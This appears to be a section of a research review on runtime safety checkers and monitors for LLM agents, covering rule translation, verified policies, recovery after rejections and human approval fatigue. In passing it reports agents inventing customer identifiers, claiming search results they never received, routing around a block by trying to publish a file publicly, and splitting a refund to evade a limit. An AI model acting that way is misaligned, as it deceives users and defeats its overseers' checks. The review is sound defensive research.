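A planning problem that is written incorrectly can be very easy to solve. In one of the benchmark's examples, block 2 is on block 3 and the task is to turn the stack upside down. If a model writes "block 2 is on block 3" as the goal, the goal is already true. The planner returns a plan with no steps, and the validator confirms that the plan reaches this goal.

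Some of the low scores reflect a formatting error rather than a misunderstood task. Models often added object types to their files, although the blocks and balls domains didn't use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this error. Dantas and colleagues rely on the Planetarium figures when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, so their conclusion rests partly on old models and a formatting error. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

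### Translation results from 2026

Newer language models do much better when the task is narrower. Balyo and colleagues asked employees of a game-testing company to describe 90 goals in ordinary language. Half of the goals couldn't be expressed in the PDDL model provided, for instance because it had no term for what the tester wanted. Six language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best.

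The most worrying errors for a safety checker occurred when a model translated a goal that PDDL couldn't express. Each model did this for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals, producing a well-formed formula that meant something other than the request. If the request had been a safety rule, the checker would have enforced the wrong condition without reporting a problem.

Writing a whole problem file remains harder. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accepted a file only if it used the domain's terms correctly, a planner solved it, a validator approved the plan and a second prompt to a language model found no mismatch with the description. Files often passed all these tests but didn't match the reference, both with GPT-4.1-mini, the study's main model, and with the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The gap between passing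 and matching was greatest in problems with durations or numerical quantities. They could test for equivalent meaning only in some domains. Elsewhere they compared the files' facts one by one, so they may have marked some correct files as wrong.

Training can help models write far more problems that a planner can solve. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B produced readable files in 76.3% of cases, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those. After training on examples, 85.7% of its files were readable, and a planner could solve 80.1% of those.

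Jiang and colleagues also returned the planner's error messages to the model so that it could repair its file. This works when an omission makes the problem impossible to solve. If the model leaves out the road between two towns, for example, the truck can't move and the planner fails. But if the model names the wrong destination, the truck can still drive there, so the planner reports no error.

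None of these benchmarks tested translating safety constraints, which may be harder than translating goals. A wrong goal is usually visible in the resulting plan, but a missing constraint has no effect until the agent does something the constraint should have prevented.

### Rules learned from an agent's own failures

A developer can avoid some of this translation by deriving rules from agents' past mistakes. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, and in the WebShop store. In some ScienceWorld tasks, the agent must select the thermometer before the substance it will measure. The wrong order can end the task immediately.

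MetaAct shows a language model some failed and some successful runs of a task. The model chooses from six types of rule, such as "do this once before that" or "don't repeat an action that had no effect", and fills in the details. A fixed program, rather than the model, then turns the choice into code that checks each action before it runs.

Before using a rule, MetaAct replays it on recorded runs. It accepts the rule only if the rule would have:

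- blocked at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs
- blocked no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect, measured on successful runs and the better failed ones
- blocked no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs.

If a rule fails, the model receives examples of the actions that the rule wrongly blocked or missed, and tries again. It gets three rounds in total.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared these checks with the same rules written into the agent's prompt. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-flash. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule.

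| Benchmark | No added rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules enforced by MetaAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| WebShop | 40% | 39% | 1% |

As with Agent-C and Soteria, the near-zero violation rates were almost certain, because the same checks that enforced the rules also defined the violations. The benchmarks' own scores are better evidence, and they rose by 10.1 points out of 100 in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop. These rules prevent wasted effort and failed experiments, so the results show how to make an agent follow a learned rule but not how to find rules against serious harm.

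MetaAct produced rules for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types, and adding a sixth type of rule to the original five didn't increase that number. Its checks on the order of selection blocked 81.2% of the actions that hand-written checks blocked, and none that the hand-written checks allowed. Of the rules that failed the replay test, 71% blocked no actions in the failed runs. The model had often described the failure in words but chosen a rule that didn't apply to it, so the translation problem remained.

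An agent also has to fail before MetaAct can learn from the failure. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, MetaAct started without rules and learned them over 100 shopping tasks. The agent broke a rule in 13% of the tasks, compared with 31% without learning. A shop can tolerate some early mistakes of this kind, but a company can't let its agent delete a customer database to learn a rule against it. For such harms, MetaAct would have to learn from simulated failures or another company's incident reports.

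### Policies with a mathematical proof

VeriGuard, which Miculicich and colleagues developed at Google, starts from a request in ordinary language, such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model writes a Python policy function that allows or rejects each action and, separately, formal conditions that the function must satisfy. VeriGuard then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or chooses the most plausible answers if no user is available.

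The language model also writes tests for the function and revises it until it passes. Finally, Nagini, a program that verifies Python code, tries to prove a statement of this form:

{P} policy function {Q}

This means if condition P holds before the function runs, condition Q will hold when it finishes. For the email rule, Q might be "if any recipient is outside the company, the answer is *reject*". If the proof fails, the language model uses Nagini's error message to correct the code or the conditions.

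On the hospital test, VeriGuard identified every forbidden request and blocked no permitted ones. On the web test, it caught 99% to 100% of the forbidden activities, while the hard-coded rules caught 58.0%. VeriGuard's precision on the web test was 91% to 95%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The proof seems to have contributed little to these results. Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The generated policy alone reduced the average rate of successful attacks from 53.5% to about 10%. Adding the steps before the proof then reduced it to zero, which left no attacks for the proof to stop. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. A proof could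 still matter for rare cases that neither the attacks nor the tests included.

### Why a correct proof can give false assurance

The proof establishes that the code satisfies the formal conditions, but not that the conditions express what the user wanted. Suppose the language model overlooks copied recipients, so it writes a condition that covers only the "To" field and a function that checks only that field. The proof succeeds because the code and the conditions contain the same mistake, and the agent can send company data to anyone it puts in the "Cc" field. Such shared mistakes are likely when one model writes both the code and the conditions from the same sentence.

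A checker will let harmful actions through if its condition is weaker than the user intended, and will block acceptable ones if the condition is stricter. In both cases the proof is mathematically correct, and somebody who trusts the word "verified" may not look for the error. Dantas and colleagues call this the false-assurance problem. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge it and state that VeriGuard's guarantee depends on the user checking the generated conditions.

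The function can also receive false information. At run time, a language model extracts the facts that the function needs from the agent's text, and the proof doesn't cover this step. In an example in VeriGuard's prompt, the text gives one recipient's email address but only the name of the other, Dona, yet the sample answer lists "dona@example.com". If the language model guesses a company address for someone who works elsewhere, the proven function will approve the email. Taking the address from the email tool's arguments would avoid the guess.

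### Remedies that researchers have measured

Asking questions helps when the wording is ambiguous. Dantas and colleagues cite a test of translation into temporal logic in which accuracy was 44.4% without help and 86.11% when a person resolved the ambiguities interactively. The test may have been small, since these percentages match 16 and 31 correct out of 36 sentences. In VeriGuard, the step that resolves ambiguities reduced the success rate of attacks through poisoned memory from 31.75% to 15%.

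Letting a model report that it can't translate a request also helps. Balyo and colleagues found that models given an early version of their prompt often invented formulas for inexpressible goals. They added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible and told the models to explain the problem instead of writing a formula. They kept this change in the final prompt, but they give no error rate for the earlier version.

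The evidence for review is weaker. VeriGuard depends on users to notice wrong conditions, but Miculicich and colleagues don't report how often users do so. Rosa and colleagues used a language model as the reviewer, and the model that wrote the file repaired it after each objection. More files then passed the checks in several settings, but a file could still pass without matching the intended problem. A human reviewer may do better, especially with concrete examples of what a rule would allow and block.

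Replay on past traces has the clearest measured benefit, which is fewer false blocks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested MetaAct's candidate rules on further recorded runs. Rules that had passed the replay test caused harmful blocking in 6.5% of cases, compared with 23.1% for rules that had failed it. The rates for what the researchers call catastrophic blocking were 0.2% and 10.0%, respectively. Replay needs successful runs as well as failed ones. When the language model was given only failed WebShop runs, it wrote a rule that would have interfered with 61.4% of the successful ones.

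Rules that nobody has tested this way can sharply reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also ran AgentSpec with rules written by a language model. The agent completed 33.6% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a household text game, and none of the 100 WebShop tasks. An ordinary agent without a checker completed 85.1% of the ALFWorld tasks and 12% of the WebShop tasks. As in the Agent-C study, though, the researchers were testing a competitor to their own system.

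Replay also lowers coverage. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted rules without replaying them, MetaAct's coverage score rose from 0.21 to 0.43, but the rules then blocked some useful actions and the agent's average score fell by 2.4 points. A developer guarding against irreversible harm might accept the lower average score to get the higher coverage.

The online shop could replay its refund check on last year's conversations and count how many proper refunds it would have blocked. If employees had recorded fraudulent claims, it could also count how many of those the check would have stopped. But if no customer received both a refund and a replacement last year, the replay wouldn't show that the check allows a customer to get both.

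## What the agent does after a rejection

When the shop's check blocks a $60 refund, the customer still has a broken coffee machine. The agent could give up, offer $50, ask an employee to approve the full amount, or keep sending the same call. The check prevents only one action, so the outcome for the customer depends on what the agent does next.

### Five responses to a rejected action

| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
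|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | Nothing more | One false block ends a legitimate task |
| Ask a person | Someone available who understands the action | Delay, or approval without reading |
| Return the reason and let the agent revise | A checker that can give a reason and an agent that can use it | Repeated attempts, or a way around the rule |
| Substitute a compliant action | A method for finding an action that passes and still serves the user | The system does something the user didn't want |
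| Replan from the current state | An accurate record of the steps that have already taken effect | Repeated or half-finished steps |

Stopping is simple, but even an accurate checker will end many long tasks this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model classifier that checks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session with 200 harmless calls is:

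1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

When an action is rejected, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer path rather than a way around the block. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control to a person, or ends the session if nobody is present. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that ending a task at the first detected attack noticeably reduced the number of harmless tasks completed, while returning feedback to the agent kept that number steady or raised it.

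Substituting a permitted call works only for some rejections. *LEANGUARD* replayed 1,613 rejections from τ²-bench and searched for a small change to each call that the rules would permit. Only 252 of the rejections came from a wrong argument, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, and the search found a permitted change for 88 of these. In the other 1,361 cases, the agent needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or no call at all. A permitted change may also be wrong for the user. In one example, the search reduces a payment from 70 units to 40 because only 40 remain in the budget, which helps only if the user can accept a smaller amount.

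Replanning matters when earlier steps have already changed something. Suppose an agent cancels a passenger's old flight and the checker then blocks the new booking. The original plan no longer applies, because the passenger now has no flight.

### The Verifier Tax experiment

In March 2026, Sah and colleagues published a study of how agents perform when a checker can reject their actions and ask for a revision. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three set-ups, for 2,970 episodes across both models.

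In the first set-up, the agent acted without a checker. In the second, called Triad, the same language model planned each step, proposed an action and then reviewed that action for general correctness. The third, Triad-Safety, added policy rules to the reviewing prompt. After a rejection, the agent received the reviewer's criticism and could revise its action.

The table compares the first and third set-ups. The last column shows policy recovery, the paper's term for the share of tasks completed after such a rejection.

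| Agent and domain | Success, no checker | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, no checker | Safe success, Triad-Safety | Success after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 6.1% |

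The safe success rate stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and set-up, and was 5.3% in the other, GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with Triad. The checker therefore helped GLM-4-9B a little on airline tasks and made almost no difference elsewhere.

The set-ups with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone, which is the "verifier tax" in the paper's title. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from about 32,500 tokens to 90,100. Some of the increase came from a planning step that both set-ups also added to every turn.

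The checker in this study was the same language model that made the proposals, so it probably missed many of the same problems the agent missed. The results are therefore weak evidence about checkers that use code to look up facts.

### Invented customer details

The most common violation was using identifiers that the agent hadn't retrieved from the system, as in the run where it looked up "John Doe". The audit found at least one such violation in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes.

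The checker's instructions help explain why it didn't prevent this. They required it to approve every tool that searches for data, because an agent has to search to identify a customer. A search for an invented name therefore passes. If the name happens to match an account, the agent appears to have verified the customer, and the checker has less reason to reject the changes that follow.

Sah and colleagues propose using code to check that every identifier appeared in an earlier tool result, but they didn't test this. The check would also have to accept details the customer typed, or the agent could never look anyone up.

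The strict audit may also have counted correct behaviour as unsafe. The paper's main example of a successful recovery is a GPT-OSS-20B airline run with Triad-Safety. A passenger claims to have booked ten hours ago, but the booking on record is older, so the checker rejects the cancellation. The agent responds correctly by explaining the policy, holding to it when the passenger insists, and transferring the case to a person. Yet the reported safe success rate for this model, domain and set-up is 0.0%.

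Either the audit counted this run as unsafe or the run wasn't part of the reported results. If the audit counted it as unsafe, that may be because the passenger supplied the reservation number, so the agent hadn't retrieved it from the system.

### Interceptions and recoveries

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted up to 94% of violations, but they call this a share of actions in the abstract and a share of episodes in the introduction and conclusion. The results section supports the abstract, since it defines the figure as the probability that the checker rejects a non-compliant proposal. That probability reached 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. The figure can't be a share of all episodes, because the recovery table lists interventions in at most 246 of 345 episodes, or 71%.

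Counting proposals also makes the checker look more effective. If an agent proposes the same forbidden action three times, the count goes up by three even though the system accepts the last proposal. The lookups with invented names probably didn't count as non-compliant proposals, since the checker had instructions to approve them.

According to the abstract, recovery ranged from 21% down to "near 0%" in complex retail tasks. The retail figure is based on three rejections in the paper's safety category, none of which led to success. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B recovered from 8 of 25 such rejections (32.0%). The larger category in the table above is better evidence, and there the agents succeeded almost as often after a rejection as they did overall.

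Across both set-ups with a checker, agents succeeded in 21.3% of episodes with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% of those with only rejections, and 7.7% of those with both. Recovery rates were therefore low mostly because the agents seldom finished any task. This comparison can't isolate the effect of a rejection, since harder tasks may lead to more rejections. The successes also include unsafe ones.

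Fewer than 5% of rejections were followed by another in the same turn. Only 28 episodes reached the limit of three, and one of them succeeded. In these episodes, the reason for rejection was the same each time, so allowing more attempts would probably have made little difference.

### Why task success rose in other studies

Reddy and colleagues' database checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success on airline tasks by 12 points, and Agent-C improved results by having the model generate another call. Stronger agents can't fully explain these gains, because GPT-4o-mini is also a weak model by 2026 standards. Giving the agent a reason for the rejection can't fully explain them either, because Sah and colleagues' checker also gave reasons.

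One likely cause is the kind of violation each checker prevented. Sah and colleagues concentrated on skipped identity checks, missing customer confirmation and invented identifiers. Because τ-bench scores the final database, preventing these violations seldom changes the result, whereas blocking a forbidden cancellation can turn a failure into a success.

The agent may not have to recover from a rejection. If the right outcome is to refuse, it succeeds as long as it changes nothing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a checker with rules that a language model had drafted from the written policy. With Llama-3.3-70B as the airline agent, calls that changed data fell from 413 to 28. Permitted changes also fell, from 54 to 26, yet task success rose significantly. Much of the improvement must have come from leaving the database unchanged.

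The effect of a rejection also depends on whether the verdict is correct. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation check was right every time, so an agent that followed its advice moved closer to a correct outcome. Sah and colleagues don't report how many of their checker's rejections were false blocks.

Even an accurate reason for a rejection can't help the agent if the rules leave no permitted way to proceed. Yu and colleagues found that their language model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. NOMOS compares each rule with the tools' definitions to catch such errors before the rules take effect. These checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

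Sometimes the agent doesn't find a permitted way to complete the task, even though one exists. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs.

### Changing the rejection message

*LEANGUARD* directly tests whether giving an agent reasons for a rejection helps. Five Qwen models worked through τ²-bench tasks under the same rules. In one condition, the agent learned only that its call hadn't run. In the other, it also learned which rule the call had broken and got a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. The table shows how many blocked actions the agent carried out after meeting the missing requirement.

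| Agent | Rejection without a reason | Rejection with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 5 of 307 (1.6%) | 5 of 276 (1.8%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8 of 141 (5.7%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 of 56 (16.1%) | 12 of 42 (28.6%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 of 57 (15.8%) | 8 of 46 (17.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 of 59 (5.1%) | 10 of 58 (17.2%) |
| All models | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

The agent recovered more often when rejections came with reasons, but recovery remained uncommon. These rates exclude cases where the agent correctly refused or helped the customer in another way, so they are not comparable with Sah and colleagues' rates. Task success averaged 72.7% without a checker, 68.9% with rejections that gave no reason and 70.9% with rejections that did. The two-point difference between the two kinds of rejection could be due to chance.

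Reasons also reduced pointless repetition. Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without reasons, and 144 calls for 104 actions with them.

Repeating the rejected call in the message may undo some of this benefit. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied small models after a failed tool call. Including the failed call in the conversation raised the estimated probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. These were ordinary tool errors, but safety rejections usually appear in the conversation in the same way.

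The position of the message can matter as much as its wording. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) gave 13 open models identical error feedback at different places in the conversation and found that behaviour varied with the placement. Keeping the failed exchange and adding a new user turn stopped a Llama model from giving up, but this arrangement wasn't best for every model.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refuses when it has no passage that answers the question. Averaged over Haiku and Qwen3-8B, the agents correctly declined to answer 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal and 83.7% after an explanation. Telling them directly what to do worked better than either. Search-R1, a model trained to use search, almost never declined. It searched more, and in 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning included a finding it had never received. A customer-service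 agent with the same fault might tell a customer that a blocked refund had gone through.

More elaborate advice doesn't reliably help. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder after tool errors. In the three main comparisons, advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 points. A revised version of the advice helped GPT-4o mini, while the stronger Sol and Claude models completed the recoverable tasks without it.

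Naming specific alternatives may be more useful. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested messages that, after a tool had silently failed, listed other tools the agent could use. Agents switched to a listed alternative in 48.6% of 484 cases, tried some other tool in 33.5% and repeated the call in 14.0%. A safety checker would have to list only alternatives that comply with the rules.

### Stronger models and workarounds

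There is little evidence about the strongest models. GPT-5.2 did better overall with Reddy and colleagues' checks, but worse on three of the tasks in which the checks blocked something.

Newer models seem to accept a clear refusal from a person. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested five families of models, and no agent carried out the denied action in 268 episodes. The result doesn't show whether the agents found another way to help. Some Claude and GPT-OSS agents also asked again for permission they had already received.

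A capable agent may find an alternative more harmful than the original action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. A checker therefore has to examine every revised action as carefully as the first. Anthropic says Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block, but does not report how often.

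The reason given for a rejection can help an agent get around the rule. If the checker reports that a refund is over the $50 limit, an agent could split it into two payments. *StepGuard* (2026) hides the checker's reasoning and returns a fixed instruction to reflect. This reveals less about how to pass the check, but it also gives an honest agent less information about what to correct.

### Asking a person to approve

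Handing a blocked action to a person helps only if the person examines it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. To check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt per person with a clearly dangerous command.

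Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting it as a replacement for manual approval, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Still, the decline over the session strongly suggests that frequent prompts make people less careful.

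Other studies found less extreme results, but people still approved many actions they should have rejected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. Participants who wrote their own permission rules beforehand approved 66.8% of such actions when a prompt appeared. The two figures aren't directly comparable because each participant's rules determined which actions triggered a prompt.

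Many people stop reviewing prompts. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. For instance, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

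A checker can reduce the burden by asking the person only about the actions it blocks. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses Anthropic's classifier, about 10% of sessions included a block, so most sessions would need no question. But *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. The person is never asked about a harmful action that the checker allows.

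People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Users surely reject some plans over quality rather than safety, and a plan may omit the dangerous detail. But the difference suggests that people judge better when they can see what an action is for. In the coffee machine case, an employee could decide on the $60 refund much more easily from the order, the price and a photo of the damage than from the refund tool's name and arguments.

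## Reported gains and costs compared

The table below gives the main results for eleven checkers, each compared with the same agent without it. In the column for completed tasks, "safe" means a task counted only if the agent also broke no rule. An empty cell means the study didn't report that figure.

| Checker | Agent and year | Test | Safety, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after | Time or computation |
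|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline gates | GPT-4o-mini, 2026 | τ²-bench airline | | 29.6% → 42.0% | Checks make no model calls |
| AgentSpec | GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | τ²-bench airline | Rules followed: 64.0% → 84.0% | 34.0% → 50.0% (safe) | $0.031 → $0.032 per task |
| FORGE | GPT-4o, 2026 | AgentDojo | Successful attacks: 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | Under 1 ms per decision (on τ²-bench) |
| Agent-C | Qwen3-32B, 2025 | τ-bench retail | Rules followed: 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% (safe) | 333 → 480 s per task (retail and airline) |
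| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | τ-bench retail | Rules followed: 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% (safe) | |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | τ²-bench airline | Rules followed: 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% (safe) | $0.32 → $0.80 per task |
| VIRF | Gemini 2.5, 2026 | SafeAgentBench kitchen tasks | Hazardous plans: 11.9% → 0.0% | 56.8% → 77.3% | 1 to 2 s per step |
| ProbGuard, warnings | GPT-4o-mini, 2025 | SafeAgentBench | Unsafe runs: 40.6% → 14.1% | 59.4% → 47.7% (apparently safe) | Under 50 ms per lookup |
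| SafePred | GPT-4o, 2026 | OS-Harm | Runs without a violation: 87.0% → 99.0% | 22.0% → 34.0% (safe) | 133,000 → 248,000 tokens |
| Vanguard | Qwen3-32B, 2026 | AgentDojo | Harmful runs: 16.6% → 5.4% | 68.0% → 68.0% | |
| Prompted forecasting gate | GPT-5.6-Terra, 2026 | HarnessAudit | Safety score: 72.5 → 78.3 | Completion score: 89.8 → 85.2 | 135,000 → 850,000 tokens (average of four agents) |
| Triad-Safety | GPT-OSS-20B, 2026 | τ-bench airline | Unsafe completions: 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% (safe) | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens |

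The AgentSpec figures come from a retest in *Soteria*. DreamGuard isn't in the table because Lin and colleagues measured how many harmful and safe runs it flagged, and those results can't be compared with the table's before-and-after figures.

### Why the results don't give a ranking

The safety column mixes two kinds of measurement. For Agent-C and Soteria, it gives the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules the checker enforced, so a score of 100% was almost certain. For FORGE and Vanguard, it counts attacks that succeeded in the test environment, which can happen even when a checker works as designed. Soteria's perfect score is therefore not evidence that it is safer than FORGE.

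An agent can also follow the rules by completing few tasks. In *Soteria*, GPT-5.4-mini attempted 43 file and document tasks. Without a checker, it followed the rules in 41.9% and completed five. With AgentSpec, it followed the rules in 93.0% but completed only one, and it broke a rule in doing so.

Many authors wrote or adjusted their rules using the same tasks on which they reported results. Reddy and colleagues chose their four airline gates with the help of GPT-4o-mini's results on the same 50 tasks. They kept the gates fixed for GPT-5.2, so that result is a slightly fairer test. Soteria's developers corrected mistaken rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. These changes were sensible, but a company's first set of rules wouldn't include them. A better test would fix the rules and then use new tasks, as Reddy and colleagues recommend.

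The choice of tasks matters just as much. The airline gates raised success by 12.4 points on all 50 tasks and by 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen because agents often broke rules in them. The overall gain depends on how often a gate fires, and one fired in about half of the 50 tasks. If a gate fired in only 5% of an airline's real requests and raised success in those by the same 19.2 points, the overall gain would be about one point, even though the gate would be just as good at stopping forbidden cancellations.

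The most comparable results from separate studies are for GPT-5.2 on the τ²-bench airline tasks. Its success rate without a checker was 61.2% in Reddy and colleagues' experiment and 63.0% in the FORGE experiment. Reddy and colleagues' gates raised the rate by 10.4 percentage points, and FORGE raised it by 14.5. But the gain from the gates has a wide margin of error, so even these results don't show which checker is better.

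### Repeated tests and direct comparisons

Few teams have repeated another team's experiment. Reddy and colleagues' replication was a repeat of their own test, with the same tasks and gates.

AgentSpec has had the most outside testing, with mixed results. Kamath and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-32B's safe success on retail tasks. In Soteria's tests, it raised safe success for three of four agents on airline tasks but lowered it for all four on retail tasks. In the MetaAct study, where a language model wrote the rules, the agent completed no WebShop tasks. Each team supplied its own AgentSpec rules and was promoting a competing system. The tests therefore show how AgentSpec performs with other people's rules but don't confirm or refute its original results.

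*Soteria* also contains the broadest direct comparison. Besides AgentSpec, it tested NeMo Guardrails, set up so that a language model judged each action, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions on an agent's behaviour at run time. All the checkers were tested on the same tasks with the same four agents. On airline tasks, the three simpler checkers raised the safe success rate in 7 of the 12 combinations of checker and agent. On retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls, they lowered it in 11 of 12. Each task was run only once, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

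That comparison didn't include a learned simulator, and none of the studies in the table tested rules, a planning model and a learned simulator on the same tasks. Researchers have tested all three kinds of checker on SafeAgentBench: AgentSpec uses rules, VIRF works out the effects of a plan, and ProbGuard estimates future risk from recorded runs. But the studies used different selections of tasks and different measures, and the VIRF team had corrected some of the safety labels. ProbGuard's developers ran AgentSpec on the same household tasks as ProbGuard but didn't report AgentSpec's violation rate.

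Dantas and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing between checkers. A developer would set a maximum delay and a minimum coverage, which they define as the share of required safety properties that the checker's language can express. Among the checkers that meet both limits, the developer would choose the one with the highest safe success rate. Dantas and colleagues found no study that reported all three measures consistently enough to apply this rule.

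We can apply part of the rule to Soteria's results by using money in place of delay. With Opus 4.6 on the file and document tasks, Soteria had the highest safe success rate and the lowest cost, so it was the best choice. On airline tasks, it beat AgentSpec by 32 points but cost more than twice as much, so the choice depends on the budget.

### A systematic review of the evidence

Dantas and colleagues also rated how far nine of the field's main claims can be trusted. They used GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels of certainty, from High to Very Low. They followed PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, searched six databases in late May 2026, and selected 38 of 71 papers.

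Seven of the nine claims received the lowest rating, including every claim about enforcing rules at run time. This rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The other two claims received Moderate ratings, but neither concerns whether a checker prevents harm. One is that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and the other is that language models usually write temporal-logic formulas with correct syntax.

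Even these ratings may be too high. GRADE normally starts evidence from observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High because benchmark tests are more controlled than most observational studies. The two claims rated Moderate had each lost one level, so all nine claims would have ended at Very Low from the usual starting point.

The review also has weaknesses. One person selected its papers. In September 2026, three of its authors independently screened 37 papers from a repeated search, and their decisions agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they also found eleven relevant papers that the review had missed, ten of which were available before the original search, and all three rejected three papers that the review had included. Only four of the eleven checkers in the table above are among the review's 38 studies: AgentSpec,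 Agent-C, ProbGuard and Triad-Safety. Some of the others appeared after the search, but SafePred was already public in February.

Some of the review's summaries also conflict with the original results:

- Dantas and colleagues write that ProbGuard kept task completion at 80.4%. The agent completed 47.7% of tasks with ProbGuard's warnings and 59.4% without them, so 80.4% appears to be the share of the original completion rate that remained.
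- They list Agent-C's delay as "not quantified", although Kamath and colleagues measured an increase from 333 to 480 seconds per task.
- One of the nine claims is that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, based on the Verifier Tax study. In that study, the rate under Triad-Safety stayed at zero in one of the four combinations of agent and domain and rose slightly in the other three.

These errors matter most for readers who take figures from the review instead of the original papers. They don't undermine the review's main conclusion that the evidence is thin.

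Researchers haven't tested whole systems against attackers, which is the most important finding for anyone deploying a checker. In many studies, researchers attack the agent, as Kamath and colleagues did by simulating customers who demanded forbidden refunds. An attacker facing the whole system could also target the checker, for example by sending malformed data to crash a gate that fails open, or by planting text that misleads a simulator. AgentDojo's attacks are older than the checkers tested on it, so the low attack success rates for FORGE and Vanguard may not hold against someone who knows how the checker works.

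### Five kinds of cost

A fall in completed tasks can have several causes, each with a different remedy. The simplest cause is false blocks, such as 40 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections. A developer can find these by auditing the log and then correct the rule. The audit needs a baseline, because agents refuse some acceptable requests even without a checker. The kitchen agent in the VIRF study wrongly rejected 16.5% of safe tasks on its own and 20.2% with VIRF, so only the 3.7-point difference can be attributed to the checker.

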